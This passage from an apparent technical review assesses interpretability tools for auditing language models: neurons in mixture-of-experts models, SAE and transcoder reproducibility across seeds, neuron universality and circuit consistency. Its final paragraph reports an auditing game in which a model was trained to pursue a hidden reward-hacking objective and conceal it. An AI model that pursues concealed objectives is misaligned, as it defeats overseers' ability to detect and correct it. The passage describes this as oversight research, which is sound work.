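The case for neurons looks stronger still in mixture-of-experts models. In these models, a small network called a router sends each token to a few experts, so each expert's neurons process only part of the data. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, tested 12 models on 58 concepts, including parts of speech and kinds of computer code. They trained sparse probes to detect each concept from between one and 64 neurons. Probes on a single expert neuron often scored close to the maximum, while single-neuron probes on ordinary "dense" models did much worse. OLMoE, which uses about one billion parameters per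 token, beat the dense OLMo-7B, which uses seven times as many. Among the mixture-of-experts models, single neurons matched concepts best in those that used the smallest share of their experts on each token.

The method gives experts some advantages. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues searched every layer of a dense model and every expert in every layer of a mixture-of-experts model, so the mixture-of-experts model had many more chances to produce a good neuron. They also tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent it. If the router sends an expert mostly mathematical text, a neuron there is tested on fewer kinds of text that could activate it by mistake.

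inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested this second possibility with a different measure, the number of distinct tokens among a neuron's strongest activations. In two mixture-of-experts models, they grouped the same tokens with k-means instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent cleanness in those models therefore came from sorting the tokens. An auditor can still use it, because the router really does sort the tokens when the model runs. But the description has to include the router's part, for example "fires on closing brackets, among the tokens sent to this expert".

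### Goodfire's case for neurons

The interpretability company Goodfire made a broader case for neurons in late 2026. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reported three findings from a study of the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

First, most of the expert neurons' activity seems to matter little. When Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of these neurons' activations on each token, the model's loss rose by 2.9%. In ResNet-50, weak activity accounted for most of a neuron's effect, but the two results may not conflict, because the studies measured effects differently. Oikarinen and Weng removed one neuron at a time and added up absolute changes, while Tigges and colleagues removed the weak activity of many neurons together and measured the average loss, in which helpful and harmful effects can cancel.

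Second, most neurons had one main function. The researchers traced which earlier neurons drove each activation and which later neurons used it, then grouped similar cases into "modes", so two texts that look unrelated belong to the same mode if the neuron does the same thing in both. Most neurons had either one mode or one far more important than the rest.

Third, descriptions written by AI agents predicted the neurons' behaviour. Given a description, a judge could tell passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. In the stricter simulation test, the researchers ablated a neuron and then put in the activity that the judge had predicted from the description. This recovered 73% of the loss that could be recovered. The agents could also use the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

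The simulation result is the most convincing of the three because it depends on what the neuron does for the model. But it covers only high activity, the range in which neurons had already done well in sorting tests. Tigges and colleagues found that the model depended more on stronger activations, which they could also describe more precisely. They also acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic.

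The first finding is less impressive in other models. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons each of 23 models had to keep to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 neurons per token to about 286,000. A small share of a large model can therefore still be far too many neurons for an auditor to read. The 7.8% figure for Goodfire's model also leaves out a "shared expert" that is active on every token. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model had to keep 12%.

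The results also depend on the text used. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which prompts and documents Goodfire used, and suggests testing the descriptions on gibberish, system prompts, malicious prompts and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. These are good tests for an audit, since a description that works on web text may fail on the unusual inputs the auditor cares about. testingthewaters also suggests checking whether a description predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

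### How neurons might acquire several meanings

Cammarata's companion essay from October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misunderstood why neurons seem to mix meanings. Instead of superposition, Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one meaning and gains related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the neuron after training might think it had two unrelated meanings.

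In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and about 2–4% are not yet understood.

The 90% figure measures something different from a much lower figure from 2023. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that GPT-4's short explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, or 1.7%. A description can correctly identify what a neuron mainly responds to and still explain less than half the variation in its activity. The models and the tools have also improved since 2023, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the neurons themselves. Cammarata says that the 90% depends on how weak an activation one still considers and on what counts as one thing.

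Comparisons between networks provide better evidence. When researchers first studied InceptionV1, an early image classifier, they found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. In versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, the smaller networks had neurons for broader concepts, such as one for many kinds of car, rather than neurons that each responded to several unrelated concepts. Superposition should get worse when a network has less room, so this result is evidence against it, at least in these networks. If the result holds more widely, the two human studies may have tested networks whose neurons were unusually hard to interpret, and someone should repeat them on the improved networks.

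Cammarata also reinterprets a well-known example of superposition, in which a car feature seemed to be spread across several dog neurons. If the network were storing the car feature there, some later neuron would have to combine the dog neurons to recover it, and Cammarata found none that did.

The weaker part of the argument is the claim that a neuron's meanings are related, because people can find a connection between almost any two things. For example, neuron 136 in ResNet-50 responds to skiing and to dog-like animals. Dogs pull sleds across snow, and this may even be how the neuron came to respond to both, but one could probably have found a connection between skiing and birds too. A fair test would mix pairs of meanings from real neurons with pairs made by shuffling meanings between neurons, then ask people who don't know which are which to rate how closely each pair is related. If the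 real pairs got no higher ratings, that would be strong evidence against the account. If the account is right, each new meaning should also grow out of an earlier one, which can be tested with checkpoints saved during training. Cammarata reports seeing this, but calls the essay informal and a working hypothesis. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study of the 90% claim.

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) is harder to fit with the claim that networks are already clean. It applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of the original InceptionV1, where researchers had studied the curve-detecting neurons in detail. The dictionaries contained curve detectors that nobody had found among the neurons, and showed that some seemingly uninterpretable neurons contributed to interpretable features. Cammarata's explanation for messy neurons concerns the later layers, whereas these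 are in the early ones. However, a dictionary can also contain directions that the network doesn't use, so the extra detectors need the same test as the car feature, which is whether any later neuron takes input from them.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examine what neurons write instead of what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for a question about a password-cracking program and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs have little in common, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases, since the program is John the Ripper. The neuron's automated description, which is based on when it fires, doesn't mention John. In the sampled cases, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This supports Goodfire's decision to define a neuron's function by its effect, although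 it doesn't show that the neuron's meanings developed from one another. An auditor should probably describe both what makes a neuron fire and what it writes, since either can seem incoherent when the other is simple.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position between the two views. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where compression is more necessary, but not in the MLP neurons, because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. Linsefors also cites as evidence that a method for splitting a model's weights into components found fewer active components in the MLPs than there are neurons. Neurons could still have mixed meanings without superposition, as the table of city and number words showed.

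If Cammarata is right about the cause, the neuron in Gemma 3 4B that responds to both "red" and "transparent" may well have responded to one first and come to respond to the other later. Even so, an auditor can't tell from its activity alone which word was present.

### Networks with random weights

Both sides need a control for how easily people and language models find patterns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. These networks had learned nothing, but their SAE features scored about as high on automated tests of interpretability as those from trained transformers.

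Even in a random network, each word has its own vector, and similar inputs tend to produce similar activity. A direction that happens to lie close to the vector for "river" will have top-activating examples full of rivers. A judge can describe that direction correctly, and the description will predict when it activates. But the pattern comes from the text and isn't evidence of what the network has learned to compute.

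The same thing could happen with neurons. A researcher should therefore repeat the procedure on a copy of the network with random weights and report both scores. If descriptions scored 0.80 on the trained model and 0.75 on the random one, most of the 0.80 would not be evidence of learning. Colin and colleagues' test of visual patterns needs this control as much as the automated tests do, because random image filters can also respond to consistent textures.

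Tigges and colleagues include baselines with random directions. These can show whether neurons are better units than arbitrary directions in the same trained network, but not how much of a score depends on training. Tests based on useful effects are less affected by this problem, because a random network has no learned ability that ablating a neuron could damage and a good description could recover.

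### Splitting one neuron into parts

When a neuron has several meanings, it may be possible to separate them without training a dictionary for the whole layer. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) introduced ROTATE, a method that splits a neuron's weights into directions called vocabulary channels. It finds them from the weights alone, without running any text through the model.

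The first step is to multiply the neuron's weight vector $w$ by the model's output matrix $U$. This gives one number for every token in the vocabulary. For output weights, the number shows how strongly the neuron promotes or suppresses that token. In a neuron with one clear meaning, a few related tokens should have extreme values and the rest should be near zero. Kurtosis measures this. If $z$ is the list of $V$ numbers, with average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then

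$$\mathrm{Kurt}(z) = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{t=1}^{V}\left(\frac{z_t-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4$$

For a vocabulary of 100 tokens, a list with one 10 and 99 zeros has a kurtosis of about 98, while a list with fifty 1s and fifty −1s has the same sum of squares but a kurtosis of only 1. Avrahamy and colleagues tested kurtosis on neurons that other researchers had already linked to single concepts. In Llama-2 7B, the median neuron in this group had a higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers.

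ROTATE then searches for a new direction $v$ of the same length as $w$ that lowers the loss

$$-\lambda \log\bigl(1+\mathrm{Kurt}(vU)\bigr) + 1 - \cos(w, v)$$

The first term rewards a sharp list of tokens. The second keeps $v$ close to the neuron, because otherwise the search could find a sharp direction unrelated to the neuron. After finding a channel, ROTATE hides the tokens that contributed most and searches again, so that the next channel has a different meaning. The researchers repeated this 50 times for each weight vector.

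To test the channels, the researchers used 100 random neurons from each of four layers. A language model wrote a description of each channel from its top tokens and top-activating examples. It then wrote 40 texts that matched the description and 40 neutral ones. A channel passed if the neuron was significantly more active on the matching texts. For comparison, the researchers also described each neuron with the SAE features that best matched its weights.

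| Share of channels or features that passed | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 18 | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 22 | Gemma 2 2B, layer 4 | Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROTATE | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Better of two SAE methods | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Random baseline | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.24 |

ROTATE did better than the SAEs in all four layers, but in Gemma more than half of its channels failed. The SAEs were also at a disadvantage, because their developers trained them to reconstruct the residual stream, not to split up a neuron's weights.

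The researchers then removed single channels. If $v$ has length 1, the edited weights are $w - (w \cdot v)\,v$. Removing a channel reduced the neuron's activity on inputs that matched the channel but largely preserved it on others, which is good evidence that the channels are distinct. The researchers also combined the channel descriptions into one description per neuron. These combined descriptions won head-to-head comparisons two to three times as often as descriptions based on activating examples.

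An auditor could use ROTATE to look for meanings that the top examples miss, such as the "John" that Shone and Dunlap found. It works best where a layer's weights align with the vocabulary, which in Llama means the middle and later layers. It also requires a concept to have characteristic words, as "skiing" does but a tendency to cover up mistakes may not.

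## Checking that an explanation comes back on a second run

A description can fit a learned feature well even though the feature would vanish if someone trained the dictionary again. An auditor who bases a finding on one feature should expect another expert to repeat the work and look for it. Whether it comes back depends on what changes between the two runs:

- the random seed, which sets the dictionary's starting weights
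- the batch order, in which training goes through the data
- the data sample, from which a researcher trains a dictionary or selects neurons
- the prompts, from which a researcher builds a circuit
- the model, which may be a later checkpoint or a separate copy trained from scratch

In practice, changing the seed makes a large difference to a dictionary, even though the model and the data stay the same.

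### Matching two dictionaries

The atoms of a dictionary have no natural order, so atom 1 in one run may correspond to atom 900 in the next. Researchers therefore pair each atom in dictionary $A$ with a different atom in dictionary $B$, and choose the pairing $\pi$ with the highest average cosine similarity. For $m$ atoms of length 1, the score is

$$\text{score}(A, B) = \frac{1}{m}\,\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left|a_i \cdot b_{\pi(i)}\right|$$

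Because of the absolute value, an atom and its exact opposite count as a match. Here are the similarities between two dictionaries for a layer with three neurons.

| | B1 = (0, 0, 1) | B2 = (1, 0, 0) | B3 = (0, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 = (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A2 = (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| A3 = (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

There are six possible pairings. The best one joins A1 to B2, A2 to B3 and A3 to B1, for a score of (1 + 0.6 + 1)/3 = 0.87. Pairing the atoms in the order listed would give 0.27. For dictionaries with thousands of atoms, the Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying every possible one.

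A quicker method compares each atom with its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, even if two atoms have the same neighbour. It would compare both A1 and A2 with B2, and the score would rise to 0.93.

An average score of 0.5 could mean that half the atoms came back exactly and the rest disappeared, or that every atom came back noticeably changed. Researchers therefore also count the atoms whose similarity passes a cut-off, usually 0.7. Two of the three atoms in $A$ pass with one-to-one pairing, and all three with nearest-neighbour matching.

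### How many features come back

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched the same feature in the other run, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. In an SAE with 131,000 features for an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, 30% of the features were shared. The share was 42% in an SAE with about 32,000 features for the much smaller Pythia-160M.

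Training more SAEs recovered some of the missing features, but slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical Pythia run still had no match in any of the other eight. Overlap fell with wider dictionaries or more active features per token, but rose with longer training.

Some of the features that didn't come back were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 on a detection test, yet the feature matched to it in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10. An auditor who trains a single dictionary will probably miss some interpretable features that a dictionary trained with another seed would contain.

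Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic. They reached an average similarity of about 0.80 with TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, and argue that researchers should report such scores routinely. This doesn't contradict the 42% as sharply as it seems to. Song and colleagues used dictionaries half as wide, compared only the decoders, and chose the training settings that gave the highest score. They also found that rare features were much less consistent than common ones:

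| Times the feature fires per million tokens | Number of features | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

This is a problem for an auditor, because a feature for hidden misconduct would presumably be near the top of the table. A low similarity also tends to reflect a real difference in meaning. A language model rated how closely the descriptions of paired features agreed, on a scale from 1 to 10. Pairs with a similarity below about 0.11 averaged 1.7, while pairs above 0.58 averaged 8.3.

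### Which kind of SAE is steadier

The two groups disagree about which training rule gives the more repeatable dictionary. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty shared more features across seeds than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. Song and colleagues found the reverse. Their L1 SAEs had many features that rarely fired, which lowered the average.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) provide the most useful evidence on this question in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. For each feature, they estimated the chance that a similar one appears in another run. They called a feature stable if it appeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it appeared in at most 5%. Here are some of their results for one layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 features in each dictionary.

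| SAE | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

These results favour Paulo and Belrose's view. The L1 SAEs had more stable features, but they reconstructed the activations less well at similar sparsity. The SAEs in the second and third rows explain almost the same amount of variance. The L1 SAE still has more stable features there, but it uses nearly three times as many active features per token.

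Dead features may account for much of the disagreement. A feature that never fires stays near its random starting point, so it won't match anything in a run with a different seed. The L1 SAEs in the table can't have had many dead features, since almost none of their features were unstable. Song and colleagues' L1 SAEs, however, had a long tail of nearly inactive features. A comparison of two kinds of SAE should therefore report the score with and without the features that rarely fire.

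### What the unstable features contain

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs in their main experiment, enough to separate stable features, which nearly always come back, from unstable ones, which nearly never do. They then removed random sets of features and measured the damage. Because unstable features fire less than half as often, they removed four of them for every stable one. Removing stable features still harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more. Unstable features also tended to respond to superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the automated descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of those of stable features.

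However, the unstable features together covered nearly the same part of the activation space in every run, so they weren't just noise. The runs divided that part up differently. For example, one run might describe a plane with the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another with (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). No atom in one run has a similarity above 0.71 to an atom in the other, but both pairs can rebuild every point in the plane.

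Gerasimov and colleagues checked that this could happen in training by building artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features lying in a single plane. The 80 features outside the plane came back almost every time, but the 20 inside it did so only about a quarter of the time.

In GPT-2, the shared region is much larger than a plane. The unstable features had an effective rank (roughly, the number of dimensions they use) of about 60% of the layer's dimensions, and any two regions that large would overlap a good deal by chance. So the finding doesn't help an auditor much to locate a particular concept. But it means that a feature's failure to come back is only weak evidence that the network lacks the information, because the information may be spread over several other features in a second dictionary.

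The share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens, so more training doesn't solve the problem. A more promising approach was to collect features from several runs, keep the ones that recurred most often, and use them to start a new SAE. After brief further training, this SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and had many more stable features. However, the auditor has to train several SAEs to get one that can be used this way.

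Seed tests also reveal a failure that scoring automated descriptions does not. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Many descriptions scored well, as Heap and colleagues had found with other random networks, but few features came back with a new seed.

### Transcoder features and their starting points

Shabalin and Piotrowski ran a similar test on TopK transcoders for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, using a cut-off of 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder. Many of the features that came back were neuron features, each of which closely copies one of the model's neurons.

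| Features in the transcoder | Shared with another seed | Share of the dictionary | Neuron features among those shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 30% | 78% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 20% | 74% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 13% | 67% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 8% | 62% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 2% | 48% |

Making the dictionary about 32 times as wide only slightly more than doubled the number of repeatable features. The widest dictionary had 22,000 of them, not many more than the layer's 20,480 positive and negative neuron units.

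The shared features accounted for 30% of all feature activity in the narrowest transcoder and 14% in the widest. This is hard to reconcile with Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that stable features contribute most of what a dictionary does. The studies used different models and kinds of dictionary, and Shabalin and Piotrowski's test was stricter because it included the encoder. Even so, an auditor shouldn't assume that the GPT-2 result holds for transcoders on larger models.

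Part of the explanation may be that many features hardly move during training, so runs with different random starting points end up with different features. In a transcoder with 262,000 features, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared each encoder direction with its random starting direction. Neuron features had a median similarity near zero, meaning they kept almost nothing of their starting directions. The other features had a median of 0.48, and many were above 0.8.

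This pattern may be specific to TopK. In a JumpReLU transcoder, most features that still fired had moved a long way, whether or not they matched a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski also acknowledge that many JumpReLU features recur across seeds without being neuron features. So their results don't show that neurons are the only repeatable structure a transcoder can find.

### The dispute over archetypal SAEs

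Starting points affect how closely two runs agree, so runs that share one can agree for that reason alone. Paulo and Belrose learned from the developers of Gemma Scope that all its SAEs had started from the same seed. They suspect that another team's success in matching features between neighbouring layers depended on the shared seed.

A larger dispute concerns archetypal SAEs, whose atoms are weighted averages of cluster centres from the data, plus a small correction. Fel and colleagues ran several kinds of SAE four times each on image models. For DINOv2, ordinary TopK dictionaries from different runs had an average similarity of only about 0.5, while archetypal SAEs were about as stable as older dictionary learning methods. They attributed this stability to the rule that keeps atoms close to the data.

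Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, argue that the runs agreed because their dictionaries had the same starting point. Each atom of an archetypal SAE starts as one of the cluster centres, and k-means finds the same centres when given the same data and seed. Two archetypal runs therefore start with identical dictionaries, while two ordinary runs start with unrelated ones. Fel and colleagues varied the encoder's starting weights and the batch order, but the stability score compares only the decoders.

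Brzozowski and Chung call a method stable if two finished dictionaries agree, and say it stabilises if runs with different starting points move closer together during training. Only stabilisation is evidence that the data determine the result.

To test for it, they trained pairs of SAEs on Pythia-160M and tracked the distance between the two dictionaries in each pair, defined as 1 minus the average similarity to the nearest neighbour. With the usual shared start, the archetypal dictionaries stayed at a distance of about zero throughout. With random starts, they began about 0.88 apart and were still 0.35 apart after 50 million tokens. Ordinary TopK dictionaries with random starts ended 0.17 apart, so the archetypal rule had slowed the convergence it was supposed to produce.

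In a second experiment, Brzozowski and Chung started ordinary TopK SAEs from the same cluster centres. The distances below use one-to-one pairing, and lower numbers mean closer agreement.

| SAE | Distance, DINOv2 | Variance explained, DINOv2 | Distance, Pythia-160M | Variance explained, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 57.3% | 0.200 | 93.7% |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 54.2% | 0.170 | 75.8% |
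| Ordinary, shared start | 0.068 | 57.0% | 0.112 | 91.4% |

The shared start made ordinary SAEs agree more closely than archetypal ones, and they also reconstructed the activations better.

Brzozowski and Chung also object to the cosine score. Cosine similarity measures angles from the origin, so atoms that are all far from the origin in the same direction look alike. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a similarity of 0.98, but subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. In Pythia-160M, centring reduced the average similarity between cluster centres from 0.362 to 0.002. Fel and colleagues report standardising the data, which would fix this, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public notebook or code library.

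These experiments cover only images of rabbits and one layer of a small language model, with no search for better settings, so the archetypal rule could still help elsewhere. The criticism of the original comparison is stronger than the new results, because two runs with the same starting point can't show whether runs with different starting points would converge.

A shared start can still be useful in an audit, because an outside party with the archived cluster centres could rebuild nearly the same dictionary and check the explanation more easily. Agreement between the two dictionaries wouldn't be evidence that the network uses the features.

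### Selecting neurons from a second sample

Neurons have the same advantage in an extreme form, because the model fixes each neuron's index. Perfect agreement on the indices shows only that both parties have the same model, not what any neuron means. The choice of neurons can still change between runs.

Holodnak, Ipsen and Wentworth (2014), in *Conditioning of Leverage Scores and Computation by QR Decomposition*, proved limits on how far leverage scores can move when the data change. Suppose a neuron has a score of $\ell$ in one sample and $\ell'$ in another, and $\theta$ is the largest angle between the spaces that the top $k$ patterns span in the two samples. Their result then gives

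$$\frac{|\ell' - \ell|}{\ell} \le 2\sqrt{\frac{1-\ell}{\ell}}\,\sin\theta + \frac{\sin^2\theta}{\ell}$$

High scores are therefore more stable than low ones, relative to their size. If $\sin\theta$ is 0.01, a score of 0.5 can change by about 2%, a score of 0.01 by about 21%, and a score of 0.0001 by 300%. In a Llama-2 7B layer, the average score at $k=100$ is about 0.009, so a typical neuron's score could change by over 20% and its rank could change considerably. In practice the changes may be much smaller, because the bound was about 100 times too large in one of Holodnak and colleagues' experiments.

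The angle can be large when two patterns are almost equally strong. Suppose two neurons fire on different tokens, with total squared activity of 100 and 99. At $k=1$, their scores are 1 and 0. If a new sample gives 99 and 100, the scores swap. At $k=2$, both neurons score 1 in both samples. It is therefore safer to choose $k$ just before a clear drop in pattern strength, and to check the selection on a second sample.

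Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, measured how consistently selection by activity picks the same neurons in OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model. For each of 169 pieces of Python, such as the keyword "for", Wilam selected the 5% of MLP neurons that responded most strongly to it relative to the same token in other roles. Selections from two separately drawn sets of prompts overlapped by 84%. Two random selections of that size would overlap by about 5%, so this is good agreement, though about one neuron in six still changed.

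### Neurons in later checkpoints and other models

The selections changed much more when the model continued training. Wilam followed them to the end of OpenCoder's main training run of about 2 trillion tokens. For 16 of the 169 constructs, the rules of Python determine some later token, such as the colon after "for x in y". Within the first 4% of training, the model was predicting these tokens about as well as it ever would, but only 14% of the neurons selected at that point were still selected at the end. Even late in training, roughly 45% of a selection changed over 20,000 to 30,000 training steps.

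Wilam then removed neurons from the final model and compared the increase in loss with that from removing random sets of the same size. Removing the current selection raised the loss on these tokens by 0.40 more than removing a random set did. For the old selection, the difference was 0.14, too small to distinguish from chance. The final model still performed the same function, but largely with different neurons.

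Neurons that left a selection returned 57% of the time, compared with 17% for similar neurons outside the selection. This suggests that each construct draws on a larger pool of suitable neurons. The selections also changed more slowly in a separate branch of training with a falling learning rate, but the data changed at the same time, so it isn't clear which change was responsible.

This is one small model, and a selection of 7,373 neurons is much broader than the circuits an auditor would want to read. Still, an auditor shouldn't reuse a list of important neurons on the next version of a model without testing it again.

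Neuron numbers don't correspond between models trained separately from scratch, so researchers have to match neurons by their activity. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared neuron activity over 100 million tokens of text in GPT-2 models trained from five different seeds. For each neuron in one model, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the others. They then calculated each neuron's excess correlation by subtracting the best correlation they found after randomly mixing the neurons in each layer. If a neuron's best match has a correlation of 0.8 and the best mixture has 0.2, its excess correlation is 0.6.

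A neuron counted as universal if its average excess was above 0.5. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 Medium (about 1.3%) met this threshold, compared with 4.16% in GPT-2 Small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M. The universal neurons usually had clear meanings, such as a particular letter, a comma just before the current token, or medical text. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed such neurons through training and found that they were more likely to stay universal late in training, and that those in the middle layers were the least likely to stay universal.

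This 1–5% isn't comparable with the 30% of SAE features that Paulo and Belrose found in common, because their SAEs described the same trained network, whereas Gurnee and colleagues retrained the network itself, which is a much harder test. Their test also misses cases where one model uses two neurons for a job that another does with one. A neuron that exists in only one model can still explain that model correctly, but an auditor can't expect its description to apply to other models.

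### Circuits from one prompt to the next

A circuit can also change between prompts for the same task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measures this for five language models on six tasks, including addition, logic puzzles and science questions. The researchers scored every unit on each of 1,000 prompts per task and kept the top 10% as that prompt's circuit. They then calculated what share of a typical circuit consisted of units that appeared in at least half of the circuits.

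With integrated gradients, the median share was 88.6% when the units were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, but 3.9% when they were single neurons. In a model with 229,376 neurons, each prompt's circuit contains about 23,000 neurons, so 3.9% is about 900 neurons. RelP gave similar results, at 78.4% and 4.5%.

However, the large units were consistent mainly because almost every task depends on them. Removing one task's common heads and blocks lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's did. For neurons, the difference was 29.4 points, so the few neurons that recurred mattered to the task and were fairly specific to it. The exception was a task about who gave something to whom, where removing them made no difference. In Gemma 2 2B, circuits of learned SAE features were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

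These results seem to conflict with Arora and colleagues' circuits of about 200 neurons, which worked on new sentences. But those sentences followed fixed patterns, and the researchers chose neurons by their effect across many sentences rather than one prompt at a time. Neurons also recurred more often here in two of the more formulaic tasks. Back-up neurons could also lower the overlap, if different prompts rely on different neurons that can do the same job. An auditor who builds a circuit from a single incident should therefore test it on other prompts that produce the same behaviour before describing it as the model's general method.

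The scoring method also affects the circuit. For the same task and model, integrated gradients and RelP gave neuron circuits with an average Jaccard overlap (the number of neurons in both circuits divided by the number in either) of 0.16. Two circuits of 100 neurons would have this overlap if they shared about 28. For circuits made of heads and blocks, changing the scoring method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. The two methods gave circuits that overlapped by 0.23 on the same task, while integrated gradients alone gave circuits for two different tasks that overlapped by 0.56.

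## Using these explanations in an audit

An auditor might cite 23 neurons, five transcripts or one dictionary feature in a report. The developer, a regulator or a second auditor must then be able to check the finding, and what they need to do so depends on the kind of explanation.

### What an outsider needs

| Explanation | To check the reported units | To repeat the selection |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | The exact model weights; each neuron's layer, number and sign; the prompts; the ablation code and the values it substitutes | The text behind the activation matrix, the scoring method and its cut-off |
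| Examples | The examples and the output they are supposed to explain | The full data set, the similarity or influence measure, the layer it uses and any random seed |
| Learned features | The model weights; all the dictionary's weights, including biases and thresholds; the prompts; the intervention code | The training text in its original order, the seed, the starting weights and the training settings |

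Explanations that use neurons take the least space to archive. A list of the 28 addition neurons in Llama 3.1 8B fits on one line. A transcoder for one layer of Gemma 3 4B takes up about 2.7 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which is still easy to store. Retraining the transcoder is harder, because it takes a lot of compute and usually gives a partly different set of features. If the model is closed, outsiders can't use a neuron's number unless the developer runs the code or grants access to the weights.

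An auditor may not be allowed to show examples, because chat logs contain private information and training data may include licensed text. This affects neurons and learned features too, because people usually describe a unit by quoting the text that activates it most. A paraphrase is a poor substitute, since different words produce different activations. One option is to publish a cryptographic hash of the text, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the text, and let a reviewer read the original on the developer's premises. The auditor should add a long random string to the text before computing the hash and keep the string private, because otherwise someone could guess a short text and confirm the guess by hashing it.

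An explanation that depends on a hosted service can become impossible to check. In September 2024 Goodfire released a website where people could chat with Llama 3 8B while viewing and changing the features of an SAE. According to a notice dated February 2026 on Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, the company has deprecated the interface and its API. Someone who had relied on the service to show that a feature was active on a particular prompt would now need another copy of the SAE. Goodfire described the layer, the training data and the loss, but an SAE trained from that description could easily lack the feature.

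Even while the service was running, Goodfire filtered out many harmful features, the ones an auditor would most want to see, although safety researchers could ask for access. But Goodfire published the weights of a later SAE for Llama 3.3 70B, and other researchers used it in an auditing benchmark in 2026.

### Searching for unknown behaviour

The hardest part of an audit is finding a problem that nobody has described yet. Researchers test this with auditing games, in which one team gives a model a hidden behaviour and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is. In a 2025 game, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a reward-hacking objective and conceal it. The auditing teams' methods included SAEs, searches of the training data and behavioural tests. Three of the four teams found the objective, but four teams are too few to show how much each method helped.

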